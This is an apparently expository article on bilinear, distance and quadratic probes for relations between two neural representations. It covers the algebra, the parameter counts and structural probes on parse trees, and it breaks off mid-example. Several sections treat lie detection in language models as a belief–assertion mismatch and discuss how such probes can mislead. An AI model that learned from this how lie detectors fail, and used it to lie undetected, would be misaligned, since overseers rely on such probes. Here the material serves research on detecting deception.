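# Bilinear and pairwise probes for relations between two neural representations

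## Reading a property and reading a relation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. Most probes take one vector and predict a property of the item it represents, such as whether a word is a noun. A relational (or pairwise) probe takes two vectors and predicts how the two items are related, such as how many steps separate two words in a parse tree or whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. Some relational probes are bilinear, meaning they multiply features of one vector by features of the other, while others measure a distance between the two vectors. Researchers have used relational probes on syntax and images, and the probes may also matter for detecting lies in language models, because a lie is a relation between what a speaker believes and what the speaker says.

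### Activations, linear probes and AUROC

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a network design that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes component by component. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in text and small patches in images. Each token has a position. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and after each layer the network holds one vector for each position, called the activation (or hidden state) of that token at that layer. A 40-layer network given a five-token sentence therefore produces 200 activations, each a list of perhaps several thousand numbers.

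Each layer adds to the activation it receives, rather than replacing it, in two steps. First, attention brings in information from other positions. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. By the middle layers, the activation at the full stop of a sentence may therefore hold much more information about the sentence than about the full stop itself.

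A probe is a separate classifier that predicts a property from such an activation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that judges the sentiment of a text and a probe that maps the network's activations to parts of speech, which the network was not required to output. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the simplest kind, the linear probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. It scores an activation x as w·x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a noun probe had weights (−1, 1.5) and constant −1. An activation of (0.5, 2) would score −0.5 + 3 − 1 = 1.5, which is above zero, so the probe would classify the word as a noun. When the property belongs to a whole passage rather than one token, a probe can score every position and take the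 mean, as the baseline linear probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) do.

The weights define a single fixed direction in activation space, and the probe reads the property by projecting x onto it. Researchers can find such a direction by training a classifier or, for truth, by taking the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. They disagree about how many concepts a network stores along directions. Under the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, all concepts have a direction; under the weak version, only some do. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version and list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one, so a single direction is worth trying but can't be assumed.

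Comparing probes requires a measure that does not depend on the cut-off between yes and no. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two true statements score 3.1 and 0.8, and two false ones score 1.2 and −0.5, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on answers from the language model Llama 3.3 70B, one probe meant to rank honest answers above lies scored 0.98 and another scored 0.196, which is informative only to someone who knows to flip the probe's sign.

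A high AUROC shows that a weighted sum can extract the information. As Belinkov stresses, probing alone does not show whether the network uses that information.

### Properties and relations

"This word is a noun" and "this statement is true" each ascribe a property to one thing, while "this word depends on that one" and "this assertion contradicts that belief" each describe a relation between two things.

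Some relations between two words can be determined by reading a property of each. To learn whether two words belong to the same word class, one can read the class of each and compare. But word classes alone don't determine which adjective modifies which noun. The sentence "The old dog chased the young cat" has two adjectives and two nouns, hence four adjective–noun pairs, and the adjective modifies the noun in only two of them. A word-class probe gives the same pair of readings for all four, so however accurate it is on each word, its readings can't distinguish "old dog" from "old cat".

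Images raise the same problem. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) ask whether the activations of two image patches reveal that the patches show the same object. Knowing that both patches show a car is not enough, since the picture may contain two cars of the same make and model. A network might still solve the task using properties, by first giving each patch an object identity ("car number one") and then comparing identities. Or it might represent the relation without assigning identities. Li and colleagues test this by fitting probes of both kinds, which seems right, because knowing that a relation needs two terms does not tell us how a network represents it.

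Relations also differ in whether order matters. If patch x shows the same object as patch y, then y shows the same object as x, so a probe for this relation should give the same score in either order. A grammatical dependency, however, is directed. In the dog sentence, "dog" depends on its head, "chased", but not the reverse.

Syntactic distance, the standard target for probes of sentence structure, is symmetric. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the number of steps on the shortest path between two words in an undirected parse tree. In the paper's example sentence, "displeases" and "everything" are two steps apart. Two words at distance one are neighbours in the tree, but the distance does not show which is the head. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, who designed the structural probe to recover such trees from activations, recover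 the order with a second probe that estimates each word's depth below the root, which is a property of a single word. A directed relation can therefore sometimes be recovered from a symmetric relation plus a property of each term, although a probe that treats its two inputs differently could also predict the direction in one step.

### A lie as a relation

Philosophers do not agree on a single definition of lying. Under the traditional one, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies if they make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it. Research on language models tends to keep only the first two conditions. Von Klinski and colleagues start from the definition that an AI lies if it "states something it believes to be false", which goes back to the philosopher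 Don Fallis. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a similar definition and note that it is broader than everyday usage, which typically also requires an intent to deceive.

As a broad working definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes is false. "Belief" is used here without implying anything about minds, and means what the model takes to be true of a proposition, as determined by a stated test, such as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours a false one. "Assertion" means the claim in the model's output about the same proposition.

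The definition is explicitly relational, and two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that the truth of a statement does not determine whether it is a lie. In the first, a man says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The statement is false, but he believes it, so he has not lied. In the second, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the statement is true, but by the traditional definition the prisoner has lied.

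For a language model, Cooney and colleagues use the example of a system that someone has fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The system lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or the training may have left it with a reflex that produces the sentence without any sense of its being false. The output is the same in all of these cases. Setting the reflex aside, the possibilities for the proposition "the sky is green" are these:

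| The model believes it | The model's output | Lie? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | affirms it | no |
| yes | denies it | yes |
| no | affirms it | yes |
| no | denies it | no |

Neither of the first two columns fixes the third. A reader who sees only the belief, or only the output, is left guessing.

Role-play is another example, because it can change the belief term while the words stay the same. A model instructed to play a staunch flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. This is sincere relative to the persona's beliefs but a lie relative to what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues use the second comparison because, they argue, users encounter the same falsehood whatever the reason for it.

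In a lie, belief and assertion differ. This relation is symmetric, in that believing p and denying it is as much a mismatch as disbelieving p and affirming it. But the two terms have fixed roles, so a probe that takes a belief vector and an assertion vector need not give the same score if the two are swapped.

In some datasets, however, a probe can predict a relational label from a property alone. Von Klinski and colleagues discard every question that the model ordinarily answers wrong, because they want to know whether a probe recovers facts that the model demonstrably has. In the remaining data, every lie is a false statement and every honest answer is a true one. A probe could therefore score perfectly by reading only whether the statement is true, without making any comparison.

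### Where the comparison could sit

If the data force a comparison between belief and assertion, what a probe must be able to compute depends on how much of that comparison the network has already computed. Let u be the model's belief about a proposition (+1 for true, −1 for false) and v its assertion (+1 if the output affirms the proposition, −1 if it denies it). Belief and assertion differ exactly when uv = −1.

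In case (a), the model has already compared the two representations and stored the result in one vector. Some direction in that vector then separates mismatch from match, so a linear probe is enough. The follow-up probe of Cooney and colleagues relies on this case. After the model has answered, they ask it "Did you lie?" and train a linear probe on the activations at its reply. They hope the question prompts the model to evaluate its own answer, which would make the result easier to read. This approach is reasonable, but a successful linear probe doesn't prove case (a), because it may have detected something that merely tends to accompany lies.

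In case (b), a single vector carries u in one direction and v in another, but nothing in it carries their product uv. This could plausibly happen at the token that marks the end of the model's turn. That token is identical in every conversation and means little by itself, so anything its activation holds about the exchange must have come from earlier positions through attention. Belief and assertion could both have arrived that way without the network ever comparing them. A linear probe can read u or v but not the mismatch between them, because no weighted sum of the two singles out both ways of differing. To read the mismatch, the probe has to multiply features of the vector by one another. This makes it a quadratic probe, with a score of the form xᵀWx, where W is a table of learned weights, one for each pair of features.

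In case (c) the terms are in two different vectors. The model's belief might be readable at the end of the question and its assertion at the end of the answer, or the two vectors might come from separate runs of the model. The same-object study by Li and colleagues is a clear example, since each patch has its own activation and the relation holds between them. A bilinear probe, xᵀWy, multiplies features of one vector, x, by features of the other, y. A probe can also compute the squared difference (u − v)², which is 0 when belief and assertion agree and 4 when they do not. Alternatively, one can read u from the first vector and v from the second with two ordinary linear probes and compare the readings by a fixed rule. For two yes/no values, this comparison is so simple that it hardly counts as a probe.

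The same comparison may pass through all three cases across the layers of one network. In early layers, the terms lie at separate positions, which is case (c). Attention then carries one term to the other's position, which gives (b). Finally, a nonlinear MLP combines them and writes the result back into the activation, which gives (a). The comparison may also stop partway if the result isn't useful to the network. If it took place between layers 10 and 30, we would expect a linear probe to fail at layer 10 and succeed at layer 30.

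In (a) the probe reads out a comparison that the network has already made, whereas in (b) and (c) the probe may be making the comparison itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues hold that probes should expose information that is already there, not "dig" for it, and by that standard a probe that multiplies two representations is suspect. This objection is strong if the aim is to show that the model represents its own lie as a lie, but much weaker if the aim is to detect the lie, because then the probe can make the comparison as long as both terms are present.

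The first step in building such a probe is to choose its form, because the form determines which of the cases it can read. The next is to fit the probe on relations with known answers, such as parse trees and object outlines, and then check whether its score reflects something in the network or only the probe's capacity. The last thing to try it on is belief and assertion, where the right answers are much harder to find.

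## What each form of probe can compute from two vectors

The form of a relational probe limits which relations it can detect, however much data it is trained on. Richer forms can detect more relations, but they have more weights and so can more easily memorise the training examples. The weight counts below assume activations of 4,096 numbers, as in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and omit the few constant terms.

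### Weighted sums

The plainest way to give a linear probe two vectors is to join them end to end. The joined vector, [x; y], has 8,192 numbers, so the probe has 8,192 weights. Call the first half of the weights w₁ and the second half w₂. The score then splits in two:

w·[x; y] = w₁·x + w₂·y

Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, set out this split for classifiers that predict whether one word entails another, as "cat" entails "animal". No term contains both x and y, so nothing the probe reads in one vector can change what it makes of the other. To see this, compare two candidates, y and y′, for the same x:

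score(x, y) − score(x, y′) = w₂·(y − y′)

A linear probe on the concatenated vectors x and y adds a score for x to a score for y, so x cancels when the probe compares two candidates for y. If the probe scores "dog" above "cat" as the noun that "old" modifies, it must also score "dog" above "cat" for "young", and by the same margin. So in "The old dog chased the young cat" it cannot accept "old dog" and "young cat" while rejecting "old cat" and "young dog". This limitation comes from adding the two scores, so any score of the form f(x) + g(y) has it, even if f and g are large nonlinear neural networks.

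Such a probe can learn how typical each item is of its role. Roller and Erk describe an earlier finding by Omer Levy and colleagues that a classifier of this kind accepts "cat entails animal" because "animal" is so often the entailed word, and therefore also accepts "sofa entails animal". To find out why a classifier with this flaw had been a strong baseline for years, Roller and Erk compared its learned weights with the contexts in which words occur. The best matches were mostly phrases such as "animals such as …", which mark a word as the name of a category. Whether a word names a category is a property of that word alone, but it is informative about entailment, and it helps a lot in a dataset where category names appear mainly in the positive pairs.

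A common alternative is to subtract one vector from the other and fit a linear probe to the result:

w·(x − y) = w·x − w·y

This is the probe on [x; y] with w₂ tied to −w₁. It has half as many weights (4,096) and the same flaw, as Roller and Erk also point out. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) reports the practical result for word vectors: the precision of the standard classifier fell rapidly as random word pairs were added to the test data.

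Tying the weights as w·x − w·y, with no constant term, makes the score change sign when x and y are swapped. This suits questions of order, such as which of two words lies deeper in a parse tree. The linear probe that Li and colleagues fit to pairs of image patches instead uses w·x + w·y, which makes the score symmetric. That probe can detect that both patches look like a car, or that neither does, but it cannot match one patch to the other.

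### Belief and assertion as an exclusive-or

The smallest case in which weighted sums fail is also the one that matters for lies, where the target is whether belief u differs from assertion v. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two. Let u and v each be +1 or −1, as before, with all four combinations equally common, and suppose the probe has perfect access to both. A weighted sum has the form αu + βv + c, where α and β are weights and c is a constant.

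| Belief u | Assertion v | Mismatch? | αu + βv + c | uv | (u − v)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | c + (α + β) | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | no | c − (α + β) | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | c + (α − β) | −1 | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | c − (α − β) | −1 | 4 |

The two matches' scores add up to 2c, and so do the two mismatches' scores. If some cut-off t put both mismatches above it and both matches at or below it, the mismatches' sum would be greater than 2t and the matches' sum would not, which is impossible because the sums are equal. The probe therefore gets at least one of the four cells wrong, so its accuracy is at most 75%. It reaches 75% with α = 1, β = −1, c = 0 and a cut-off of 1, where it flags the model denying what it believes, passes both honest cells, and misses the model affirming what it disbelieves.

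The AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, which is worse than the accuracy suggests. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves matches as matches and mismatches as mismatches, but reflects every score around c. So for every mismatch that outscores a match, there is a mirrored match that outscores a mirrored mismatch. Matches therefore outscore mismatches exactly as often as the reverse, and ties count as half.

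An ordinary fitting procedure may not even reach the 75%. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a programming exercise, fits a linear regression to the four cases and gets weights of zero, so the model predicts 0.5 for every case. According to *The XOR Problem*, a university course chapter, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof of this limit in 1969, and funding agencies read it as a sign that neural networks were a dead end.

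Multiplication removes the difficulty. As the last two columns of the table show, the product uv and the square (u − v)² each separate the cells perfectly. They also carry the same information, because u² and v² are always 1:

(u − v)² = u² + v² − 2uv = 2 − 2uv

If the model in some dataset lies only by denying things it believes, the last row of the table never occurs. The weighted sum u − v is then 2 for the remaining mismatch and 0 for both matches, so a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 1. If the other kind of lie appears later, it scores −2, and the probe would rank it as more honest than honest answers.

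A linear probe's score can be misleading even when every cell contains examples. A weighted sum can always confine its errors to any one cell, so its best accuracy is 100% minus the share of the rarest cell. Suppose half the examples are honest, split evenly between affirmations of things believed and denials of things disbelieved, while 45% are denials of things believed and 5% are affirmations of things disbelieved. Then u − v can reach 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9 without testing whether u and v agree, and its score would drop if the rarest cell became more common. A good score from a linear probe therefore means little unless we know how many examples are in each cell.

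All of this assumes that the network has not already stored the exclusive-or along a dedicated direction, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation that models commonly store it this way.

### Squared distance

Squaring a difference brings in a product, and the distance probe does this with whole vectors. It first applies a learned linear map B, a table of weights with k rows, which reduces each activation to k numbers. It then takes the squared distance between the results, ‖B(x − y)‖². Writing M for BᵀB and multiplying out gives

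‖B(x − y)‖² = xᵀMx + yᵀMy − 2xᵀMy

The first two terms are the squared lengths of x and y after the map, so each depends on only one vector. The third multiplies features of x by features of y, so it is a bilinear probe with weight matrix −2M. A distance probe is therefore a bilinear probe with the two length terms added and M restricted to matrices of the form BᵀB.

The length terms can make the dot product and the squared distance disagree. For example, when k = 1 and x is mapped to 1, mapping y to 1 gives a product of 1 and a squared distance of 0. Mapping y to 3 instead raises the product to 3, which suggests closer agreement, but also raises the squared distance to 4, which suggests less. If all mapped vectors have length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2(Bx)·(By), so a smaller distance always means a larger dot product. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) assume unit length in *A Non-Linear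 Structural Probe* to relate distance to attention.

M = BᵀB is symmetric, so xᵀMy equals yᵀMx. Swapping the inputs turns x − y into y − x, and squaring removes the sign, so a distance probe gives the same output in either order and cannot represent the direction of a relation. Its output is never negative, and it is zero whenever the two vectors are identical.

A less obvious limit is that the probe applies the same map B to both vectors. This is reasonable for two words or two patches, which have the same role in the relation. It is less reasonable for belief and assertion if the network represents belief along one direction in the first vector, x, and assertion along another in the second, y. A single row of B could add the two directions together, but it would then also pick up x's component along the assertion direction and y's component along the belief direction. Giving each vector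 its own map, as in ‖Bx − Cy‖², avoids this but doubles the number of parameters.

Two variants keep the idea of distance but change its behaviour. White and colleagues replace the plain dot products in the expansion with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. With their radial-basis kernel the squared distance becomes

2 − 2·exp(−‖B(x − y)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This has no more weights than before. For a given B it also ranks pairs in the same order, because it rises whenever the ordinary distance rises. But it levels off at 2, so fitting concentrates on pairs that are close together and largely stops caring how far apart the distant ones are.

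The other variant adds a fixed offset r and asks whether x + r lands near y. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) tests vector arithmetic of this general kind, under the name of a translational probe, alongside a bilinear one. Expanding the offset version gives

‖x + r − y‖² = ‖x − y‖² + 2r·(x − y) + ‖r‖²

which is a squared distance plus a linear probe on x − y. The linear part changes sign when the inputs swap places, so this form can represent direction where a pure distance cannot.

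The map B has 4,096 weights per row, hence 262,144 for 64 rows.

### Bilinear probes and rank

A bilinear probe drops the restriction on M and lets any feature of x multiply any feature of y:

xᵀWy = the sum, over all i and j, of Wᵢⱼ·xᵢ·yⱼ

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, give a geometric interpretation of this formula that answers the objection to weighted sums. When x is fixed, the formula is a linear probe on y with weights Wᵀx, so the weights change with x. The probe can therefore score "dog" higher when x represents "old" and "cat" higher when x represents "young", provided that the activations contain something for the probe to match, such as a mark showing which phrase each word belongs to.

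A bilinear probe's score can also depend on the order of the two vectors. Let x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), and let W have a single nonzero weight, a 1 that multiplies the first feature of the left-hand vector by the second feature of the right-hand one. Then xᵀWy is 1 and yᵀWx is 0. A symmetric relation doesn't need this order dependence, so the weights that allow it are wasted. Li and colleagues remove it by using one learned map for both patches, with a fixed sign of +1 or −1 on each mapped feature. Their probe resembles a distance probe without its length terms, except that a negative sign lets agreement on a feature count as evidence that the two patches don't belong together.

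The freedom is expensive. A full table W at width 4,096 has 4,096² = 16,777,216 weights, about 2,000 times as many as the probe on [x; y]. Researchers usually cut this down by limiting the rank, the number of feature pairs that the probe may multiply. With rank k, W factors into two narrow tables with k columns each, and the score becomes

(p₁·x)(q₁·y) + (p₂·x)(q₂·y) + … + (pₖ·x)(qₖ·y)

Each p measures a feature of x, and each q measures a feature of y. The probe has 2 × 4,096 × k weights, which is 524,288 at rank 64 and 8,192 at rank 1. The two inputs can come from different layers or even be different kinds of vector. For example, *Before the Choice* (2026) uses a probe of this kind to score possible answers against an activation of the language model Gemma 4 31B. The activation is x, and y is a vector built from the model's input embeddings of the candidate answer's words. The probe then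 turns the scores into probabilities across the candidates.

The rank a bilinear probe needs depends on the relation. Rank 1 is enough for belief and assertion, because if p₁ extracts u and q₁ extracts v, the score is uv. A rank-1 bilinear probe therefore solves the problem that the linear probe on [x; y] cannot, with the same 8,192 weights. For "same value" with N possible values, rank N is always enough, with one product per value. A smaller rank may be enough if the probe can place the values well apart in fewer dimensions, but the margins between neighbouring values will be narrower.

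A diagonal W needs fewer weights (4,096) because each feature of x multiplies only the same-numbered feature of y. However, it misses any match between differently numbered features, and there is generally no reason to expect matching features to have the same number.

*Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) adds the feature-by-feature products of two word vectors to their concatenation [x; y] and finds that the combination performs consistently well. Its explanation, which fits the algebra, is that the concatenation captures whether each word is typical of its role, so on its own it might suggest that an apple is a kind of animal, while the products capture whether the two words are similar.

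A pure bilinear form has no terms that depend on x or y alone. Appending a constant 1 to each vector adds these terms, which makes the linear probe on [x; y] a special case of the bilinear probe.

### Products within one vector

For a vector z that represents both belief and assertion but not how they compare, the quadratic probe's score is zᵀWz. The weights Wᵢⱼ and Wⱼᵢ multiply the same product, so only about half the weights are independent. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the total number of parameters as d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 for width d, including linear terms and a constant. At width 4,096 that is 8,394,753. In that paper's tests on whether a word is singular or plural, a linear probe at width 512 took 38 seconds to train and a full quadratic probe took 44 minutes. At width 768, the full quadratic probe exceeded the computing budget. The linear probe was at least as accurate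 at every model size, as one would expect for a simple property.

For an exclusive-or, the full form is far more than one needs. Choose a single direction w that reads the sum u + v. When belief and assertion match, the projection is +2 or −2, and when they differ it is 0. Squaring gives 4 and 0:

(w·z)² = (u + v)² = 2 + 2uv

So 4,096 weights suffice, as many as in a linear probe on z. The information lies along one direction, but a single cut-off can't extract it because the mismatches fall in the middle, with matches on both sides. When a single-direction probe fails, it makes sense to look at the whole distribution of its scores before concluding that the direction is useless. In a real activation, other features would add noise to the projection, and w may be hard to find.

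The bilinear and distance probes are both special cases of a quadratic form on the joined vector [x; y], which is a weighted sum of products of entries within x, within y, and between the two. The bilinear probe uses only the products between x and y. The distance probe uses all three kinds, but a single matrix M determines all their weights.

### Read-then-compare and small networks

When the relation depends on a property of each item, one can fit a separate linear probe to each vector instead of fitting one probe to both. This method, read-then-compare, applies a fixed rule to the two readings, such as "report a mismatch if the signs differ", and takes 8,192 weights for a yes/no property. For a property with many values, such as an object's identity, Li and colleagues have each reading give a probability for every value, then multiply the two probabilities for each value and sum the products.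 This sum is the chance that independent draws from the two readings would give the same value.

For belief and assertion, read-then-compare is nearly the same as the rank-1 bilinear probe. Both compute one number from each vector, and comparing the signs of the two numbers is equivalent to multiplying them and keeping only the sign of the product. The bilinear probe needs only examples labelled "match" or "mismatch", but it can learn any pair of features whose product predicts those labels. Read-then-compare needs separate labels for belief and assertion, but each of its readings has a meaning that researchers can check on its own.

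It compounds the errors of the two readings. If each reading is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the comparison is right when both readings are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. It also fails for relations that the chosen properties don't determine, as with word classes and "old dog".

A multilayer network is the most flexible of these forms. With one hidden layer, it takes h weighted sums of [x; y], replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function), and adds up the outcomes with a second set of weights. *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations* (2016) added a hidden layer to a classifier on joined word vectors precisely to see whether it would capture the interactions that Levy and colleagues said a linear one could not. Two hidden units are enough for the exclusive-or:

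ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v − u) = |u − v|

This value is 2 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Each hidden unit adds 8,192 weights and a few other parameters, so a network with 64 units is about the size of a rank-64 bilinear probe.

A small network can also compute relations that no sum of pairwise products can. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the question "Is it false that the sky is blue?" Whether it has denied that the sky is blue depends on the combination of the answer and the word "false". If the activation at the answer holds these two separately, detecting a mismatch with the model's belief requires a product of three values, and a bilinear probe has only products of two. Instead of using a network, a researcher can work out by hand what the answer asserts and use that as v, which is simpler and much easier to check.

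Probes more flexible than a quadratic one may often be only slightly more accurate. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of probe to identify the coloured shapes in a picture from a single vector summarising the image. The linear probe made 37% fewer errors than a trivial guess, and the quadratic probe, which also uses products of the vector's entries, made 63% fewer. A four-layer network with about 46 times as many weights as the quadratic probe made 64% fewer. These results cover only one kind of relation in one vision model.

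### Weights against a few thousand pairs

Labelled examples of lies are scarce, so a realistic dataset has a few thousand pairs. With 3,000 pairs, the linear probe on [x; y] and the rank-1 bilinear probe each have nearly three weights per pair, the rank-64 probe has about 175, and the full bilinear probe has about 5,600.

Even the smallest of these ratios is a concern, because a linear probe with more weights than examples can generally fit any labels, even random ones, as long as no item appears in more than one pair. Accuracy on the training pairs is then no evidence that the probe has learned the relation. Testing this requires pairs made of new items.

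Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured probes' capacity to memorise by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random rule for which word in the sentence it attaches to. A bilinear probe of rank 1,000 scored 82.4% on these rules, and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 93.0%, slightly higher than its score on real grammar. Both probes were trained on nearly 40,000 sentences, so a shortage of data does not explain these results.

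Additional pairs help less when they repeat the same items. Cao and colleagues fit a full bilinear matrix at width 4,096 for each of seven classes of word pair, about 117 million weights in all. They used 2.7 million word pairs from running text, but the 95,066 pairs of opposites among them come from only 137 pairs of word senses.

With a few thousand pairs, a full bilinear probe on the raw activations is hard to justify. One can start at rank 1 and raise the rank only if accuracy on new items improves, or reduce the activations' dimension first. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reduces them to 16, 32 or 64 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which activations vary most and needs no labels. At 64 dimensions, a full bilinear probe has only 4,096 weights. But the relation may lie along a direction with little variance, which the reduction would remove.

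In the table below, z stands for a single vector, and constant terms are again left out of the counts.

| What the probe should detect | Simplest adequate form | Score | Weights at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How typical each item is of its role | linear on [x; y] | w₁·x + w₂·y | 8,192 |
| Which item has more of some quantity | linear on x − y | w·(x − y) | 4,096 |
| A mismatch that the network has already computed | linear on one vector | w·z | 4,096 |
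| A mismatch between two yes/no values in one vector | quadratic, rank 1 | (w·z)² | 4,096 |
| A mismatch between two vectors, with labels for each value | read-then-compare | signs of p·x and q·y | 8,192 |
| A mismatch between two vectors, with labels only for the relation | bilinear, rank 1 | (p·x)(q·y) | 8,192 |
| Closeness, regardless of order | distance, k rows | ‖B(x − y)‖² | 4,096 per row; 262,144 for 64 |
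| A directed relation, or one that matches many features | bilinear, rank k | xᵀWy | 8,192 per rank; 524,288 at 64; 16,777,216 in full |
| A relation that depends on three or more values at once | network with h hidden units | weighted sum of ReLU units | about 8,192 per unit |

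## Fitting a distance probe: syntactic trees

Parse trees are a good target for learning to fit a distance probe because hand-annotated treebanks give the correct tree distance for every pair of words within each of thousands of sentences. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether some linear map B makes the squared distance between two words' activations, x and y, equal to the number of steps between the words in the tree after B is applied to both activations. Their structural probe fits ‖B(x − y)‖² to this tree distance.

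### From a tree to a table of distances

In the sentence "Old dogs near cats bark", "bark" is the root under Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme used in most of the studies below. "Dogs" depends on "bark", "old" and "cats" depend on "dogs", and "near" depends on "cats". The upper right half of this table gives the tree distances, and the lower left half gives invented predictions from an imperfect probe.

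| | old | dogs | near | cats | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **old** | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **dogs** | 0.8 | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **near** | 2.8 | 2.1 | – | 1 | 3 |
| **cats** | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | – | 2 |
| **bark** | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | – |

The path from "near" to "bark" runs through "cats" and "dogs", so their distance is 3. Turning the tree into distances loses only the direction of the links. Hall Maudslay and colleagues prove that an undirected tree and its distances determine each other, since the pairs at distance 1 are exactly the links.

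The correct distance between two words depends on the annotation scheme. In a rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, "near" would depend on "dogs" and "cats" would depend on "near", so "cats" would be three steps from "bark" instead of two. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that the language models BERT and ELMo matched Universal Dependencies better than this rival in most languages. A low score may therefore mean that a network organises sentences differently from the annotators.

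### The loss, the spanning tree and the depth probe

The network's own weights stay fixed, and only B learns. For a sentence of n words with activations h₁ to hₙ, the loss is

(1/n²) · the sum, over all i and j, of | tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Hewitt and Manning sum this loss over the training sentences and adjust B by gradient descent. A sentence of n words has n² ordered pairs, so the factor 1/n² stops long sentences from dominating. In the table, the ten errors add up to 2.2. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so the loss is 4.4/25 = 0.176.

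To recover a tree from predicted distances, one computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. A simple method is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and accept each one unless it would close a loop. In the table, this accepts the four correct links: old–dogs (0.8), near–cats (0.9), dogs–bark (1.1) and dogs–cats (1.5). If the prediction for cats–bark were 1.3 instead of 1.7, the loss would rise only to 0.208, but cats–bark would come before dogs–cats, so the tree would attach "bark" to both nouns and drop the link between them.

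Hewitt and Manning score the probe in two ways. The undirected attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true links that the spanning tree contains, so it is 100% for the original predictions and 75% after the change. The distance correlation is a rank correlation between true and predicted distances, and it includes distant pairs as well as linked ones.

The depth probe has its own map B, trained so that ‖Bh‖² approximates a word's number of steps from the root. That number is 0 for "bark", 1 for "dogs", 2 for "old" and "cats", and 3 for "near". The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

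### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning fitted both probes to ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They used parsed news text from the Penn Treebank. When a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' activations.

| What the probe reads | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
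| No activations: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Those vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
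| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The baselines are still instructive, although these models are long out of date. The untrained recurrent layer mixes context into each word's vector but has learned nothing about language, so its score shows how well a probe can do using word identity and position. BERT-large scores nearly 23 points higher. The same baseline reaches a distance correlation of 0.73, so a fairly high correlation alone is weak evidence of syntax.

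Reviewers pointed out that a bilinear probe could instead predict each word's head, as many parsers do. Hewitt and Manning agree that a more flexible probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test the stricter hypothesis that distances between all pairs of words are a global property of the activation space.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because the squared distance fitted better, but they did not settle why. Hall Maudslay and colleagues credit Andy Coenen and colleagues with later motivating the squaring theoretically, based on embedding trees in Euclidean space.

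No map of any rank can make plain distances match the example sentence's tree exactly. "Old", "cats" and "bark" are each one step from "dogs" and two steps from one another. If plain distances matched the tree, "dogs" would lie exactly halfway between "old" and "cats", and also halfway between "old" and "bark". "Cats" and "bark" would then occupy the same point, although they should be two apart.

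Squared distances solve the problem by giving each link its own perpendicular direction:

- bark = (0, 0, 0, 0)
- dogs = (1, 0, 0, 0)
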